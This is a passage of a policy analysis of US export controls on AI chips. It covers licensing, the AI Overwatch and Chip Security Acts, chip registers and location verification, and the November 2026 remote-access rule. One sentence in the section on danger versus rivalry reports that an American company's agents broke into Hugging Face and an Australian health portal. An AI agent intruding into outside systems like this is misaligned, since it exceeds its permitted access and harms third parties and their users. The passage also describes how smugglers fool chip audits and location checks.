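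BIS decides these applications case by case. It considers US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The last two criteria give the host government a reason to strengthen its controls and cooperate. BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US system. Malaysia has no legal duty towards the United States to police its data centres, but it now has a strong commercial motive to do so. Its trade minister had announced disclosure requirements for data centres the week before the rule came out.

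Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent do not need the licence. Instead, the exporter must report each month's transactions to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, each report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product and its classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

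Suppose Microsoft and the Singapore company each order 10,000 identical chips for neighbouring buildings in Johor. The Singapore company's supplier has to wait for a licence, while Microsoft's supplier files a report. BIS can justify the difference because it has more power over an American parent company if the chips go missing. The reports also give BIS a record of who received what, which an unconditional exemption would not provide. But the rule does not require BIS to share that record with Malaysia, which would need it to supervise either building.

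### The AI Diffusion Rule

The five-country licence replaced the far more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days, in January 2025. The rule is the only attempt so far to set how much AI compute every country could have. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination and sorted destinations into three tiers.

The first tier held the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, which could buy chips almost freely. The bottom tier held arms-embargoed countries and Macau, for which BIS would deny licences by default. Every other country was in the middle tier and had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, or roughly 3% of what OpenAI was using by the end of 2025.

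There were several ways to obtain chips beyond the cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards it, and a country could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington. Companies could also get approval for much larger data centres if they met security standards. A cloud company from the first tier could build data centres in many countries under one such approval if it kept at least 75% of its AI compute in first-tier countries and put no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

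The rule also covered models. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have needed a licence, and a companion foreign direct product rule extended this requirement to models trained abroad on US-controlled chips. Published weights were exempt, on the view that a licence is pointless for something anyone can download.

This was an unusually complete division of responsibility. Each country had a tier and a cap, and the United States would count the chips. But the tiers followed diplomatic ties, and India had the same base cap as Malta. No middle-tier government had agreed to its cap. Poland and Portugal were in a lower tier than Germany and Spain, although all four belong to the EU's single market.

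The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and US partners. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, removing the tiers, the control on model weights and the approval scheme for data centres, but keeping the worldwide foreign direct product rule for chips. BIS can therefore still stop a shipment of chips almost anywhere, but it no longer has a licence requirement specifically for the weights of a frontier model, which would be far easier to move than the chips used to produce them.

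### Congress and the AI Overwatch Act

The controls described so far are regulations, which the executive can rewrite on its own. The AI Overwatch Act would put some of them into statute. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, days after the executive eased controls on the H200, and senators from both parties introduced their own version in April.

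The bill divides chips into two tiers. For the lower tier, BIS would have to send Congress the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving a sale to a company from a country of concern. Congress could then block the sale by joint resolution, as it can under the law on arms sales. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to block an arms sale, none of which succeeded, because Congress needs two-thirds majorities to overcome a veto. The notice would still make each chip sale public and politically harder to approve.

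BIS would have to refuse every licence application for chips in the upper tier. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, starts that tier at a TPP of 21,000, or at a density of 21 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H200, which has the same processor as the H100, falls just below both thresholds, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are in the upper tier. Any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 would enter the upper tier at a TPP of 4,800, to stop companies from designing new chips to fit under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. The Senate text would also cancel existing licences for countries of concern and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".

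The White House has since added provisions on Chinese access to US chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland says the ban on Blackwell-class sales lasts at least 18 months.

The Act is not yet law. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, together with the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines and the Chip Security Act on location tracking. The last committee chairman whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December 2026. When Eastland reported this a day later, Congress had not released the final text or passed the defence bill. The defence bill has passed every year for more than half a century, so it will probably pass again. Last year, though, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed at a late stage.

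### Licences for the machines

Export controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips China can make, but do not affect the chips it already has. The United States cannot limit China's production alone because the key suppliers are ASML in the Netherlands and, for several other steps in chipmaking, Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron.

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology, and a year later it took over the licensing of two further models that the United States had been controlling. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export control list in July 2023. Both countries' rules cover exports to most of the world without naming China, and officials decide case by case. This makes the controls easier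 to defend under trade law but harder for outsiders to assess.

States would normally agree on such lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has kept common lists of arms and of civilian goods with military uses since 1996. It changes its lists by consensus, and because Russia is a member, new entries have been very hard to agree since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Even a listed item creates only a weak obligation, because each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, gave every member a veto over the others' sensitive exports to the Soviet bloc. Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore and China are not members of Wassenaar. The United States and its partners have therefore adopted matching national controls, and BIS has waived some of its licence requirements for countries that do so. These controls cover the important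 suppliers, but if one country drops its controls, the others have no claim against it.

As Eastland describes it, the MATCH Act would give American officials a deadline for negotiating with key allies, after which the administration would have to impose the controls extraterritorially. The legal basis would again be US origin. ASML's EUV light sources, for example, come from its subsidiary in San Diego. If the Netherlands did not agree to the controls, ASML could have a Dutch licence for a sale that US law forbade.

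Much of the dispute is about maintenance. Chipmaking machines need regular servicing, so a service ban would gradually disable those already in Chinese factories. Negotiators have softened the bill so that companies would need US permission to service restricted tools, rather than being banned outright from doing so. The Dutch have a commercial interest as well as a jurisdictional one, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

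### China's mirror claim

China has drawn up a similar rule. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the goods' value. The rule would also cover goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the US rule covers chips made with American tools. The ministry said it would decide case by case on licences for advanced chips, the machines that make them and AI research with potential military uses.

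In principle, a Dutch machine bound for Taiwan could need permission from the Dutch, US and Chinese governments. In November 2025, after a truce between Presidents Trump and Xi, China suspended these Chinese rules until 10 November 2026. They apply again unless China has renewed the suspension. The suspension never covered China's licence requirements for direct exports of several rare earths, which date from April 2025.

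The Chinese claim is wider than the American one in one respect, because US law normally exempts foreign products whose American content is below 25% of their value, or 10% for a few destinations. It is also much harder to enforce, because customs officers cannot see a trace of dysprosium in a motor. Still, a government that accepts origin as a ground for US jurisdiction over TSMC will struggle to explain why China cannot claim jurisdiction on the same ground.

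### Danger or rivalry?

The case for export controls is that they take effect before a model exists, apply at the point in the supply chain with the fewest suppliers, and carry penalties that companies take seriously. BIS justifies them on the grounds that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and military planning. There is some evidence that the controls are having an effect. Khawam reports that Alibaba's leading AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the field within five years at 20% at most, and gave the shortage of computing power as the main reason.

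One criticism is that the controls are self-defeating. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under arms-export rules, after which foreign manufacturers developed satellites without American parts and sold them as free of US controls. The article also reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite comparison is only partly convincing, because foreign firms could build a competitive satellite without American components, but nobody has yet done the same for a leading AI chip. Huawei's sales are also partly due to Beijing, which discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips when Washington allowed them. But the warning is sound over a longer period, because each extension of US law gives more companies a reason to look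 for other suppliers.

A deeper objection is that the controls assign duties by nationality and rivalry, and take account of danger only indirectly. Under the Senate's Overwatch text, for example, BIS would have to certify before approving a sale that it did not harm the US lead over the buyer's country in total installed processing power. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the bill, also argues that American firms should not have to wait behind customers in countries of concern. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* listed "the Maduro regime of Venezuela" among the countries covered, but the later Senate text does not name Venezuela, a change that is very unlikely to reflect a new assessment of Venezuelan AI.

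Supporters of controls based on a company's headquarters reasonably reply that a model's danger depends partly on who controls it, and that BIS cannot inspect a training run in Shenzhen. Where a government can compel its companies to help the military, a company's headquarters is a crude but usable guide to where its models may end up. Exporters can also look up where a company is headquartered, but not the purpose of a future training run.

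That answer covers deliberate use by a hostile state, but not accidents or loss of control, which can start in any laboratory with enough chips, including those in countries that face no licence requirement. The rescinded control on model weights did depend on the model's training compute, but it too applied only when the weights left the country. US chip licensing does not apply to an American company that trains and tests a frontier model on chips at home, and an American company's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal in 2026.

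## Tracking chips after they are sold

An export licence covers one transaction, but a chip can change hands several times and run for years. US law still applies to the chip after each resale, but BIS has no routine way to learn that a foreign owner has sold it.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how quickly chips become hard to track after they are sold. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. Others go through server makers or a few big distributors, which sell mainly to a scattered network of small resellers. The original exporter is not liable for a later diversion unless it knew of the plan. The foreign reseller is liable under US law, but prosecutors would need to have its managers extradited before trying them. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*,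 Grunewald said that smuggling usually starts with a legal import into a third country such as Malaysia. A shell company there relabels the chips, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others as many as 10,000.

A continuing duty would require someone to show periodically that the chip is still where the licence allows. If an owner failed to account for a chip, BIS could investigate without waiting for it to be found in a place such as Shenzhen.

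### Registers, inventories and inspections

The basic tool is a register that links each chip's serial number to an owner and a location. BIS's licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many it still has. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although BIS has required data centres in a special approval programme to keep them and report every six months.

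Inventory reports are cheap, but owners can forge them. An auditor can check the reports for a random sample of chips against invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald expect these checks to catch only smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to test that the machines work in addition to reading the labels. Video inspections cost less, but an owner could substitute an AI-generated feed, so the auditor has to make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

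BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The sample can be quite small. If an owner of 10,000 chips has smuggled 5% of them, a request for 60 has about a 95% chance of including a missing one:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If only 1% of the chips are missing, the chance that a request for 60 chips would reveal this falls to about 45%, and BIS would have to request about 300 to get back to 95%. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace failed chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one fleet. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, and a yearly request for 60 would raise removals to 105, or about 1% of its chips.

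### Location checks by signal delay

A location check uses a landmark server, a computer whose position the checker knows. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from the server to the chip and back, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to this limit. The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables take detours and routers add delay.

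Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Johor, just across the strait. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km and rules out China. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer in the missing chip's place, but it would not have the key. If it forwarded the question to the chip in Shenzhen, the reply would arrive too late.

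A quick reply proves that a chip is near the landmark, but a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from nearby Johor over a congested line. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that software can estimate a chip's position by combining its distances from several landmarks. It is still difficult to tell which side of a border a chip is on. A 1,000 km circle around Hanoi includes much of southern China, so a reply to a landmark in Hanoi would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond to rule China out.

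Avellar and Grunewald list several ways to cheat the location check. An owner can delay replies to hide a chip's position, or use unusually fast private links to make it seem closer than it is. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km. Someone who controls a landmark server can fake the measurement. The check also cannot find a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip has to be running and online to reply.

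The costs are modest, at less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have already built a rough version for Nvidia's H100.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original Senate text gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location checks on covered chips. Later versions allow more time and more choice. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved one of these versions in March 2026. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a detailed version to the House defence bill.

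Under the June text, the Secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI data-centre chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Any of these would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that the Secretary considers reliable
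- location checks through a landmark server
- another method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern

The Secretary would have to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year. A review of stronger mechanisms would follow within two years, and the Secretary would then have up to two more years to require them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to these deadlines and to the word "periodic". Rehman claims no legal expertise, but is right that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can prepare.

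The Act would give the US government a new control responsibility, because the Secretary "shall" require the mechanisms. Much of the rest is optional. The Secretary "may" keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and "may" demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain. The final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The Secretary could also waive any of the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if the Secretary found, among other things, that they put an undue burden on US competitiveness.

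In the running example, a US cloud company could vouch for its own chips in Johor. The Singapore company would probably have to accept audits or location checks, unless the Secretary found it reliable.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version of the bill would require the equivalent of ten more full-time staff at BIS and cost $12 million through 2031. Ten more people cannot inspect data centres around the world, so companies and private auditors would do most of the checking.

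As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not yet passed the annual defence bill, which includes the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports that negotiators made few changes to the three chip bills in the package, and that the Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Negotiators therefore seem to have kept the choice of mechanisms.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

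The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would encourage people inside smuggling networks to report them. The Senate has passed the bill and sent it to the House, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A person whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10% to 30% of the fines the government collected. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting platform and would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawful reports.

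An informant could reveal things that no location check can, such as who really owns a shell company. But the reward depends on the fines collected, and the government cannot collect fines from a shell company that has vanished. The scheme should therefore work best against distributors, server makers and cloud companies with assets the US government can reach.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the customer installs an open-source program on its servers that sends data about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The customer can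 use the data to show BIS auditors what hardware it has and where. The system also checks cryptographically that Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips are genuine, but the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, lacks this feature.

Nvidia had already required Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the tracking software if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, many fewer than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

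The new requirement is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, and Nvidia can change it. Nvidia has not announced a start date. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, either. But it plans to inspect some sites in person after delivery.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives were more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says they told him "of course we can do this", but never in writing. Nvidia did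 not comment. It now requires some customers to use its tracking software, so it is hard to argue that tracking its recent chips is infeasible, though smaller designers may find it harder.

A second worry is security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that American and allied customers buy the same chips, so a hacker who broke the mechanism could locate sensitive government systems or disable them. It criticised an earlier Senate bill, which would have required officials to study ways of modifying how chips function. The June text says the Act does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity, and applies no requirements to chips in the United States. That answers much of the objection, but if designers put the same firmware in every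 chip, American customers would still get any flaw in it.

Beijing has also cautioned Nvidia about building security vulnerabilities into its products, and Chinese officials stopped domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after security reviews, according to Parameter's *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock*. Nvidia replies that customers can inspect its monitoring software's code and that the software cannot switch chips off, Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. But the software also measures how heavily customers use their chips and how much power the chips draw, which is much more than a location check needs. A foreign government could reasonably object to an American company collecting that data, even if it does not fear a kill switch. A narrower tool that returned only a signed reply would be easier to defend.

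Townhall also warns that chip tracking could drive customers to foreign suppliers. The location checks themselves would be cheap, so most of the cost would probably come from paperwork, audits and delayed sales.

### Who should keep the register?

The manufacturer has the best technical access. Nvidia knows the serial numbers, can update the firmware and can ask a customer for data without going through the customer's government. But it also profits from the sales that a register might call into question. When investigators looked into Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore suspected of diverting chips, chief executive Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIS still put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but whoever is right,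 a government should not have to rely on the seller's count. Nvidia's records may also have gaps, because it does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

The exporting state can check a register against its licences, combine several manufacturers' lists and punish false entries. The June text would let Commerce do most of this. Its main weakness is that other governments may not trust the United States with the locations of all their AI chips. US inspectors would also still need the host state's consent to enter a building. Like the November rule on chip exports, the June text does not require Commerce to share its record with host states.

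An international body could in principle register both American and Chinese chips, including those that are never exported. States would first have to agree on a treaty, such as the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, and agree to disclose hardware that their armed forces or intelligence services might use. The body would also need more than signal delays to track chips, because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes that method as relatively imprecise.

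For the next few years, the exporting state is the most realistic holder of a chip register, with manufacturers supplying the data. Requiring it to give each host state the entries for that state's territory would cost little and make the register useful to more than one government.

### What a chip's location cannot show

A register covers only the chips entered in it, so it would miss chips smuggled earlier and Huawei's chips. The June text also leaves out chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

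Tom's Hardware considers it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips in a building from its power consumption alone (cited in The Vanguard USA, 2026). A few heavily used chips can draw as much power as many lightly used ones, and cooling adds to the total. Power data can still reveal a large mismatch, such as a company that has imported thousands of chips but uses hardly any electricity.

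Even a perfect register would not show what the chips are computing, or for whom. The Singapore company's chips in Johor could respond to every signal on time while its Chinese-owned customer used them to train a frontier model.

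## Renting computing power across borders

A company that rents a chip in a foreign data centre sends data to it over the internet and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. For years BIS held that export law did not apply to this. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that view to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

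The advice became harder to defend after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China, because Chinese companies could still rent the restricted chips abroad. BIS first responded with warnings. In May 2025 it announced that supplying chips or services to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese-headquartered firms was a "red flag", a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve before going ahead. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS was concerned that the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An ordinary commercial chatbot seemed to fall outside that concern. The January 2026 policy that reopened some chip sales to China also required buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

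### Two unfinished fixes

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and those customers' owners. The companies would also have had to tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers, so BIS did not need to argue that a cloud service was an export. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty, and BIS has not issued a final rule. The proposal would not have covered the Singapore company in the running example unless it resold an American provider's service.

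The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of most of BIS's powers, so that BIS could restrict foreign adversaries' access to American technology through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate has not passed it, and it lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS issued a rule in November 2026 even though the bill had not become law.

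### How section 744.24 works

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided about issuing it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations.

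Formally, the section requires a licence for the hardware, not for the rental contract. A company needs the licence to export or re-export AI chips or servers, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or with an ultimate parent there, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The usual licence exceptions do not apply, and BIS decides applications case by case.

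The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close ally, and can belong to an American company. But as National Law Review points out, the section does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A Chinese firm that rents 2,000 chips from an American cloud company therefore triggers the licence requirement if the chips are in Johor, but not if they are in Texas. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so this is a large gap. The 2024 proposal would have covered American providers at home, but would have required them only to identify customers and report, unless BIS imposed special restrictions.

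An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together. These are centres that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link between them is enough.

The headquarters test follows the ultimate parent, as it does in BIS's older chip controls. The new rule's customer checks go further, because they must establish whether anybody located in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls the customer, directly or indirectly. BIS says in the preamble that it wants to stop companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the founder of a Singapore-headquartered start-up lives in Shenzhen and controls most of its votes, the checks would flag the start-up even though it has no Chinese parent company. Holland & Knight reads the rule as stretching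 "ultimate parent" to include control, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) likewise describes firms owned or controlled from these countries as covered.

The rule enforces these checks through future chip sales. A server maker that wants to sell to the Singapore company must ask for the results of its customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. If the Singapore company refuses or cannot answer, the server maker is presumed to know of a prohibited use until it resolves the doubt. This is probably the most effective part of the rule, because the Singapore company previously had little reason to find out who owned its best customer and may now be unable to buy chips unless it does.

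A company can also come to need a licence years after its chips are delivered. Suppose the Singapore company buys 5,000 chips to serve a Malaysian bank and a university, and both later leave. If the Chinese-owned firm then takes over 2,000 of the chips, BIS treats the change as a transfer within Malaysia, even though no chips cross a border. The Singapore company would need its own US licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original export. Sellers must therefore warn buyers about it when they deliver chips without a licence.

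Operators of services that were already running when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions".

The only exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products, posts or videos. Someone must still file a report with BIS, and the chips must do nothing else for the covered company. A Chinese video app could keep ranking its clips on rented chips in Johor, but it would lose the exclusion if it also used them to generate clips. BIS considers recommender systems less of a threat to national security, which is reasonable, but the exclusion makes the licence requirement depend on what the chips are computing, which the operator may be unable to see. The hardware readings may not help much, because some newer recommenders use the same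 transformer design as chatbots.

The rule can also apply when the customer is from an unrestricted country. It covers access "to or for" a covered company, and the preamble applies this to a customer that trains models for such a company, takes part in the training or provides models to it. A laboratory in Singapore that trained a model on contract for a client in Beijing would be covered if it rented enough chips. "Providing" models is much vaguer, and on a literal reading, an Indian start-up could bring the data centre it rents from within the rule by selling a subscription to a Chinese manufacturer. BIS probably did not intend that, but a cautious data-centre operator will now ask its customers who their own customers are.

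### One customer or all of them?

Suppose a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of four unrelated Chinese companies. Each company has access to about 8 million TPP, and the four together have access to about 32 million. Does the operator's supplier need a licence?

The rule does not make clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all covered customers combined. In the preamble, BIS introduces the control as applying to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a covered country, which suggests a separate count for each customer. But BIS's summary describes data centres that supply significant volumes of compute to "companies", and the plural appears again for later changes of use and for the 90-day deadline. Law firms also differ. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as compute for "a"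 covered company, while WilmerHale adds up what the covered companies receive.

Counting all covered customers together is the better reading of the rule, though not a certain one, because the rule defines its target as a data centre and what it supplies. Counting each customer separately would also let a Chinese group stay under the threshold by spreading its rentals among affiliates. The argument for separate counts is that BIS wants to prevent the training of advanced models, and four unrelated companies with 500 chips each cannot pool them for one training run. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and the counting method in their comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027. Until BIS clarifies the point, a careful operator has to add its covered customers together.

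### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold translates directly into a speed. Dividing by 16 bits gives the number of 16-bit operations per second:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17

That is the rated speed of about 758 H100s. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also exceed the threshold, as would five full racks of its GB200 system. Real training runs lose time while chips wait for data or for each other. At 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of the rated speed, the chips perform about 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so:

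3.0 × 10^17 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days

10^25 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds ≈ 386 days

The second figure is the time needed to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold for its strictest model rules. The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters.

| H100s rented | Aggregate TPP | FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
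| 758 | 12 million | 2.3 × 10^24 | 386 |
| 3,250 | 51 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 158 million | 3.1 × 10^25 | 29 |
| 32,500 | 515 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 9 |

A developer that can train with 8-bit numbers gets up to twice as many operations from the same TPP, which would cut the 386 days to about 193. Even so, the rule starts to apply well below the scale of a frontier training run. 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the rescinded control on model weights.

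Most of the activity just above the threshold will therefore be something else, such as running a finished model for customers, adapting one to a particular job or training a mid-sized one. BIS says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. Its limit is also stricter than earlier thresholds. The AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer have 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and BIS's guidance of May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 95 servers with eight H100s each draw only about 1 megawatt before cooling.

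There is still a reasonable argument for a low threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit speed. The run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and produced a model close to the best of its time. A cluster of that size has about 32 million TPP and would need a licence under the new rule. With 758 H100s, the same run would take about four months.

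Because TPP doesn't account for how long chips are used, a Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, even though it could perform only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A company that rents 750 for two years stays below the threshold and could perform almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated providers. If it joined them into one cluster, the five sites might count as linked, but each operator might not know about the other four. A limit on total FLOP would cover both long rentals and rentals split among providers, but somebody would have to keep a running count for each customer across all its providers.

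### Does the 2018 statute cover a service?

The 2018 Act lets BIS control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of "items", meaning goods, software and technology. It lets BIS control services only when US persons provide them for one of a short list of purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. That list does not cover a Singapore company that rents out chips for a commercial model, so BIS has to show that the rule regulates the chips.

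For new sales, BIS has a good argument that it can forbid buyers from renting to Chinese companies. It has restricted the purposes for which buyers may use American goods for decades, and it is hard to see why such renting could not be one of the forbidden purposes. The licence requirement applies to the seller's shipment of the item.

The argument is weaker for chips that an operator already owns. Export regulations count a change in an item's end use as an in-country transfer, so BIS can compare the operator with a factory that buys an American machine tool to make car parts and then uses it to make missile parts. But the factory has changed what it does with the machine, while the operator is still renting out computing power and only the customer's nationality has changed. Calling that a new end use comes close to regulating the service, which BIS had said it could not do.

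The 90-day deadline has the weakest legal basis. If an operator was already serving a Chinese company before the rule, it receives no new shipment and the use of its chips does not change. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. The threatened penalty is a restriction on future exports, which BIS clearly has the power to impose, so the deadline may be less a legal duty than a warning that the operator will get no more chips if it misses the deadline.

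US courts have owed agencies less deference on such questions since 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. A company may still struggle to get a ruling, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review. A court might consider the question only if BIS penalises someone who then contests the penalty. Congress could settle it sooner by passing the Remote Access Security Act or the AI Overwatch Act's provisions on overseas data centres.

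### BIS's claim that the ban already existed

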